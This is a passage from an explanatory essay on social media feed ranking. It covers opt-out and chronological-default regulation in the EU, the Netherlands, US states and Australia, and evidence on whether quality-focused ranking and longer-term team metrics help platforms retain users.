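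The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user, but lets them keep the profiled version as the default. Choosing the other version has little effect if the app later switches back. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to preserve that choice.

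New York and California went further for children, passing laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor a feed ranked using data about that minor. Australia's plan is closer to the European approach on this point, because it would let people opt out of ranking. Mosseri criticised the plan in September 2026, when it was still under consideration.

A right to opt out helps a person who dislikes the ranked feed, but it does little for conversation if only 1% of their friends use it. A different default would change many friends' feeds at once. If people kept a chronological default as often as they kept hidden like counts, about 35% of an author's readers would have a chronological feed. The author might then get more replies, depending on how the old ranking treated friends' posts, but the readers would lose the ranking's protection against spam and unreliable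 sources. A default that demoted spam but ignored predicted engagement would keep some of that protection, though a law requiring chronological order might forbid it.

### Would a better feed lose to a worse one?

A law applies to all the large platforms in a country, so none of them loses users to a rival by obeying it. A company that gives up growth voluntarily can lose users this way. Competition from TikTok quickly led young American adults to cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Social platforms are also more vulnerable than most businesses, because each person who leaves gives their friends one less reason to stay. If a company rejects a change that would have added 4% to its daily users, a less scrupulous rival may gain those people, some of whom would have become regular writers.

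However, several companies have found that better content keeps more users over time. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos purely by clicks and began to count how long people watched. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos and Facebook's cut in notifications followed the same pattern. Participants at the workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality signal increase long-run retention. In Lawfare, a group with long experience of working in and studying large platforms argues that companies that want to last must look beyond engagement and support healthy, enjoyable connections between people.

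These are mostly the views of people who built the systems, and companies have more reason to publish a success than a failure. They also use "quality" to mean very different things. Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam and scams, from what he calls sensitive content, which includes nudity, hate speech and partisan posts. Both attract engagement, but clickbait disappoints people and eventually drives them away, whereas sensitive content typically keeps them coming back. When platforms asked users directly about sensitive content, the platforms were often disappointed to find that people felt fairly positive about it.

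If that is right, a company acting only in its own interest will reduce clickbait but leave much of the hostility. Milli and colleagues' finding that readers were content to keep attacks on their opponents supports this prediction. Other findings count against it. Polarising articles made readers of a European newspaper less likely to subscribe, and most of the altered rankings that Stray and colleagues tested appeared to increase time spent on X, including at least one that favoured bridging posts.

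How a company makes money may determine which kind of evidence it acts on. The Knight-Georgetown Institute sees the most promising experiments at services that don't depend on selling ads by the view or click. The dating app Hinge, which some users pay for, asks people how their dates went. Its survey would record a bad date as a failure even if the user had scrolled for hours beforehand, which an engagement log would count as a success.

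Some improvements wouldn't require a company to give up anything it values. Cunningham notes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement while their leaders care more about retention, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies often tie employees' performance reviews to engagement. A team can therefore earn a bonus for a change that its chief executive would reject after seeing the results a year later. Judging teams by longer tests would stop some of those changes without slowing growth. It wouldn't stop a change that permanently brings in more visitors but leaves the regulars with less to say to each other, because that change would still count as a success when measured by the number of users.
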